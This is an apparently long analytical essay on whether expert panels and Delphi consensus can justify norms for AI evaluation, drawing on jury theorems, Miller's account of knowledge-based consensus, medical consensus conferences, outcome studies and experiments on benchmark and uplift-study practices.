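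### Do they make the same mistakes?

Anonymity does not guarantee that Delphi panellists' errors are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because voters may share evidence, concepts and methods, or work under the same distractions. Experts on AI evaluation read many of the same papers and test many of the same models.

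If the correlation between panellists' errors is 0.2, the formula for correlated errors used earlier for panels of language models implies that 100 panellists, or even 1,000, carry about as much information as five independent ones.

For yes-or-no votes, a simple model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the shared evidence is helpful on 80% of questions, where each panellist is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right only 30% of the time. A single panellist is right on 62% of questions, and the majority of a panel of 11 on about 75%. A panel of 101 reaches about 80%, and larger panels can't exceed that, because the majority is already nearly always right when the evidence is helpful and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved more generally that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

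Better evidence can therefore improve a panel's accuracy more than extra members can. If a new trial raised the share of questions with helpful evidence from 80% to 90%, a panel of 11 would be right about 84% of the time, more often than the panel of 101 would be without the trial.

The model also shows why the first two premises are hard to satisfy together. Panellists' errors are independent only among questions with the same kind of shared evidence, and when that evidence is misleading, panellists do worse than chance. A panel's members may still be competent on average, but that average covers questions with helpful evidence and questions with misleading evidence, and across the full set their errors are correlated.

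### Is there a right answer?

The jury theorems apply only if one answer is correct regardless of who is on the panel and how they vote. Many norms about evaluation methods meet this condition. For example, if testing several wordings of each prompt makes conclusions about which model is better more likely to be correct, then a panel that recommends doing so is right, whether or not anyone has checked.

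Other norms are conventions, such as the order in which a report lists its results. Any sensible order will do if everyone uses the same one, so agreement is useful in itself and the choice needs no formal proof.

Philosophers disagree about whether correct answers exist for norms that depend on values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorems don't require moral truths independent of people, since a standard that a society had already settled would also be enough. But no society has settled such a standard for action thresholds on AI risk.

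The encyclopedia suggests that ambiguity is often the real problem in political questions, and it affects AI panels too. "Should developers run a laboratory trial before release?" could mean "Would a trial give a more accurate estimate of the risk?" or "Is a trial worth the delay?" A panellist could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other. If half the panel answers the first question and half answers the second, the total doesn't measure support for either.

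A panel cannot reliably answer even a clear factual question if all the existing evidence is compatible with both answers. The best possible group of experts can still be wrong, so an organiser who needs a reliable answer will have to run a study.

### What the voting rule preserves

Condorcet's theorem concerns simple majorities, but most Delphi panels require more support. Suppose half the norms on a questionnaire would improve evaluations, and each of 11 independent panellists has a 60% chance of supporting any one of these and a 40% chance of supporting any of the others.

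| Rule | Good norms that pass | Bad norms that pass | Share of passing norms that are good | Share of failing norms that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (6 of 11) | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| At least 75% support (9 of 11) | 12% | 0.6% | 95% | 47% |

Under the stricter rule, a norm that passes is very likely to be good, but nearly half of those that fail are also good. Failure to reach consensus is therefore very weak evidence against a practice, including the five on which the Evals-Consensus panel did not agree. The 95% figure also depends on the panellists' judgments being independent. If they share misleading evidence, bad norms will pass much more often.

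Discussion can preserve knowledge that a vote would lose, such as one panellist's discovery of a scoring bug in a popular benchmark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trade-off in which sharing sources makes panellists more alike but gives each of them a wider range of evidence to judge from.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Outsiders often have to decide whether to trust experts' agreement on a claim without being able to check it themselves. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that trusting the agreement is reasonable when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He considers several rival explanations: the experts might be right by luck, something might have misled them all, or they might have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth.

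A 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the effects of atomic radiation is an example of the last kind. Leading geneticists presented a united view despite major disagreements about what range of exposure was safe. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject of radiation safety, and they believed the public would cope poorly with scientific uncertainty. A reader who took their agreement as evidence about safe doses would have been badly misled.

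Experts can agree on a mistake without anyone planning it, as they did about stomach ulcers. Bacteria caused the ulcers, as a few researchers had argued, but for about thirty years from the mid-1950s scientists agreed that the cause was excess acid. Miller lists several separate reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist's 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower standing. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace years of antacids with a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to help change his colleagues' minds.

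Each of these influences affected different people, so a diverse panel would not necessarily have cancelled them out.

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- Social calibration: the experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by what they agree on.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: several different kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion.
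- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background and interests.

All three are matters of degree, and meeting them makes knowledge likely but not certain. To show why diversity is needed even when the evidence looks good, Miller imagines that many kinds of study agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Someone then discovers that tobacco companies helped to fund all of them. The funding is now a better explanation of why the studies agree, even though the studies themselves are the same.

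For AI, the conditions are easiest to meet for modest norms. Evaluators, regulators and academics can all agree that a report should name the model version, they mean the same thing by it, and failed attempts to repeat tests provide several kinds of evidence for it. But the claim that recent models greatly help beginners in the laboratory lost its consilience when the virus trial pointed to a different conclusion from the benchmarks. Vaguely worded norms are weakest on calibration, because people can agree to the same words while meaning different things by them.

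### Miriam Solomon's doubts about consensus conferences

Medicine's long experience with consensus methods may offer only limited support for using them for AI. According to Wilde's review of her book *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), the philosopher Miriam Solomon found that medical consensus conferences tended to take place after researchers had resolved the controversy. In recent decades, organisers have given the panel an evidence report that seems to determine its conclusion in advance. Solomon therefore sees the conferences as rituals for communicating results with authority. She notes that scientists who want to settle a controversy usually look for more evidence instead of calling a conference.

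Wilde doubts that the evidence report always settles the matter. Conferences on the same controversy have sometimes reached conflicting conclusions. Experts can disagree about which studies a report should include, how much weight each deserves, and whether the results apply to patients unlike those in the trials. People with the right background knowledge may be able to resolve such disagreements by discussing them, and that seems plausible for AI as well. No report on the virus trial could establish by itself whether the result applies to a trained biologist or a much stronger model.

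Other philosophers have defended the conferences. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* reviews objections to Solomon from Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel. It takes a middle position and proposes assessing in retrospect what difference the public forum made at the US National Institutes of Health conferences. Such a study would be more informative than further argument about what conferences could do in principle.

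If Solomon is even mostly right, medicine's record is weak support for AI panels, because they would have a harder job: they often have to agree before anyone has run the trials, whereas a medical conference could announce what trials had already shown. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time, and observes that some of the key evidence about AI, such as what people use the models for, remains very limited.

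### Medical guidance checked against outcomes

Researchers have sometimes compared a panel's judgments with what later happened to patients. One of the best examples is a study of coronary revascularization that Harry Hemingway and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001. Before recruiting patients, they had a nine-member panel use the RAND/UCLA method to rate when it was appropriate to perform bypass surgery or angioplasty, in which doctors widen an artery with a small balloon. They then followed 2,552 people who had undergone coronary angiography in London, for a median of 30 months.

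By the panel's ratings, bypass surgery was appropriate for 1,353 of these patients. The 26% who received only drugs were about four times as likely to die or have a heart attack during the study as those who had the surgery (hazard ratio 4.08, 95% confidence interval 2.82 to 5.93). Angioplasty was appropriate for 908 patients. The 34% who received only drugs were more likely to have chest pain later than those who had the procedure. The relation between ratings and outcomes held along the whole scale, not only at the cutoff for "appropriate".

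Treatment was not randomized, so doctors may have avoided operating on people who were already too frail. The fourfold difference is so large that frailty probably explains some of it. But the panel finished its ratings before the study began, so it could not have adjusted them to fit these patients. The result is therefore evidence that the ratings contained information about who would benefit.

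This can be true even though Shekelle and colleagues found that separate panels often disagree about individual scenarios, because noisy ratings can still be right on average. The panel also had unusually good evidence, since researchers had already compared bypass surgery with drug treatment in several randomised trials. Its success is weaker evidence about panels that have hardly any trials to consult.

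Reporting guidelines have a more modest record. CONSORT-AI builds on CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials first published in 1996. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues combined evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors, so the checklist may not explain all of the difference.

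Complete reporting does not by itself make a trial better. A team can report that its doctors knew which treatment the next patient would get, and so could steer healthier people into one group. This helps readers by warning them to distrust the result, but the result is just as biased. A reporting checklist improves trials only if researchers read it early enough to change their plans, or avoid bad methods because they will have to report them.

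Rules on sharing data have more direct support. Kelly and colleagues cite research by Miske and colleagues (2026) showing that journals that require authors to share data publish more reproducible results, meaning that other people get the same answer from the same data and analysis. They take this as evidence that such practices are more than recommendations. This is a good example of checking a norm against an outcome, but reproducibility is a limited outcome, because anyone with the data can reproduce a misleading score from a benchmark that measures the wrong ability. Kelly and colleagues also cite work on a harder test, which found that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up with new data.

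Accepted practice in medicine has often failed when researchers finally tested it. Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, went through ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found 363 that tested an established practice:

| Result of the test | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The practice was no better than what it had replaced, or than doing less | 146 | 40% |
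| The practice worked as believed | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Many of the practices had also spread without any formal panel. Still, doctors had accepted all of them, and in studies good enough for a leading journal, they were about as likely to fail as to pass. An AI evaluation norm that experts support but nobody has tested doesn't deserve much more trust than these practices did.

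### When "validated" means "rated important"

Some recent frameworks for evaluating health AI are described as validated because most panellists thought their contents important. MAS-AI, the Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence, is a Danish guide for hospitals deciding whether to buy an AI system. It covers nine domains, including safety, economics and ethics. In *Validity and transferability of Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence*, Fasterholdt, Schrøder and colleagues asked 95 people at workshops in Denmark, Canada and Italy to rate each part as not, somewhat, moderately or highly important. A domain passed if at least 70% of participants rated it moderately or highly important.

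All nine domains passed in all three countries, and the researchers concluded that the study had "confirmed the validity" of the domains. Yet they define validity as how accurately a study measures what it claims to measure. The test didn't include any hospital decisions, so the ratings can't show whether MAS-AI helps anyone identify a good system.

The ratings are also less reliable than the conclusion suggests. The study had only one round, and Fasterholdt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it more like a survey than a Delphi. The Italian participants never rated the nine domains directly, so the researchers calculated those ratings from answers about smaller topics. Five of these topics fell below 70% in Italy, including equity, at 63%. The researchers suspect that the many engineers in the Italian group underestimated ethical and legal issues.

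They also raise a more basic doubt, that the procedure may not be sensitive enough to detect problems with the chosen domains. Few people would say that safety or cost is unimportant when choosing a medical device. Organisers could test this by adding items that sound reasonable but that they know are useless. If the panel rates those highly too, its approval of the other items is little evidence that they are useful.

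IMPACT, a framework for judging the advice that generative AI gives in intensive care, went through a more careful process. Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, had 42 people vote once on six domains and 24 smaller items. An item stayed if at least 70% called it necessary and at least 80% called it relevant. The researchers report the first figure as a content validity ratio:

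content validity ratio = (number who say "necessary" − half the panel) / half the panel

If 30 of 42 people call an item necessary, its content validity ratio is (30 − 21) / 21, or 0.43. If everyone does, the ratio is 1. Despite its name, the ratio is only the percentage of people who called the item necessary, put on a different scale.

Twenty-one items passed. "Next-step planning" got 29 votes, one short of the 30 it needed, and the steering committee dropped it along with two others, saying they overlapped with items that had passed. The committee's eight members had voted on the framework they were overseeing, so the researchers recalculated the results without them. The same three items failed to reach 70%, but two of the 21 that had passed fell just below the relevance cutoff, at 79%. Twenty-five of the 42 voters were from Taiwan, where the project began, and no patients took part.

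Yeh and colleagues say they have established only content validity and have not yet linked IMPACT scores to patient outcomes, which they plan to do next. In their reliability test, eight clinicians used the framework to score AI-written reports on intensive care cases and agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement). This agreement doesn't show that the higher-scoring reports would save more lives.

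Face validity means that a tool looks suitable to the people who will use it. Content validity means that experts judge its items to be relevant and to cover the subject. A panel checking for these can notice that a checklist for intensive care omits urgency, or that nurses read an item differently from doctors. Hospital staff are also more likely to use a tool that makes sense to them. But neither kind of validity shows that a higher score is associated with better care. To test that, researchers would have to score the advice from several AI systems and compare how patients fared under each.

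Such a check could well have an unwelcome result. Yeh and colleagues themselves cite research in which language models answered 84 to 90% of medical licensing exam questions correctly but scored only 45 to 69% on assessments based on clinical practice. Many experts must have thought those exams were relevant, since countries use them to license doctors.

### Experimental tests of AI evaluation norms

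Many AI benchmarks have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, looking at what each claimed to measure and how. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Many benchmarks claimed to measure something abstract that has no agreed definition, such as reasoning. The reviewers made eight recommendations, including defining what the benchmark is meant to measure, sampling tasks that represent it, and analysing models' errors.

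These recommendations are sensible, but they rest on the reviewers' judgment and on ideas from psychology. The review shows that benchmarks often omit the practices, but it does not establish how much the omissions distort conclusions. Researchers could investigate this by counting how many recommendations each of the same 445 benchmarks follows, then checking whether the benchmarks that follow more of them predict more accurately how models perform elsewhere.

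An experiment would be more convincing, because people who follow good practice may also be more careful in other ways. For a norm about benchmarks, it could go like this:

1. Make two versions of the same benchmark, one that follows the norm and one that doesn't. For example, experts might have removed ambiguous questions from only one.
2. Score the same models on both versions.
3. For each pair of models, use each version to predict which will do better on new tasks that resemble real use.
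4. Test the models on those tasks and count the correct predictions.

If the version that follows the norm is right more often, the norm tracks validity for that kind of benchmark. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct would take about 360 independent comparisons for each version. Twenty-seven models can be paired in 351 ways, but those pairs are not independent, since each model appears in 26 of them. Researchers would therefore want many models and several benchmarks. They would also have to run most of the tests themselves, because published scores rarely come with the settings used to produce them, as the *Evaluation Cards* audit found.

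Two studies from 2025 did something close to this. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues used 30 benchmarks and 375 models to examine how well benchmark results from small models predict which design choices will work best in larger ones. Predictions were better when a benchmark clearly separated good models from bad ones and its scores fluctuated little during training. Changes to the benchmarks, such as dropping noisy sections or averaging results from several points in training, generally made them more reliable. But the study tested the larger models on the same benchmarks as the small ones, so it is strong evidence that these practices make scores more dependable and much weaker evidence that the scores measure the intended ability.

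*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding criterion, which was how well each method of choosing questions predicted the models' ranking on a different benchmark of the same ability. It compared simpler methods with one that picks questions to suit each model's estimated ability, as some computerised exams do for students. Choosing questions to suit the model predicted the ranking better, even with far fewer questions. The second benchmark could share some of the first one's flaws, so a comparison with real work would be better still.

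Norms for uplift studies are harder to test because each study is slow and expensive. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees described threats to validity such as developers updating a model halfway through a trial, comparison groups using AI anyway, and participants differing greatly in AI skill. They suggested remedies such as fixed model versions, shared conventions for comparison groups, and training to even out participants' AI skills. Nobody has yet shown that trials using these remedies predict real effects better.

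A trial can test some of these remedies while it answers its main question. In the next virus trial, researchers could randomly assign half of the AI group to a day's training in using the models. If training makes no difference to success, a norm that requires it would waste time. If training doubles success, the norm matters a great deal, but before adopting it a panel would also need to know whether the people of concern would be skilled users, which somebody would have to find out separately.

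Reporting norms are much easier to test, because the test subjects are readers. An institute could take a finished trial whose result a larger trial has since checked, and write two reports of it, one giving only the success rates in each group and the other adding the range of effects compatible with the data. Each policymaker would read one version, chosen at random, and estimate what the larger trial found. If those who saw the range made more accurate estimates and were less overconfident, the institute would have direct evidence that publishing the range leads to better conclusions. If they did no better, the panel should find a clearer way to present uncertainty before recommending it to everyone.
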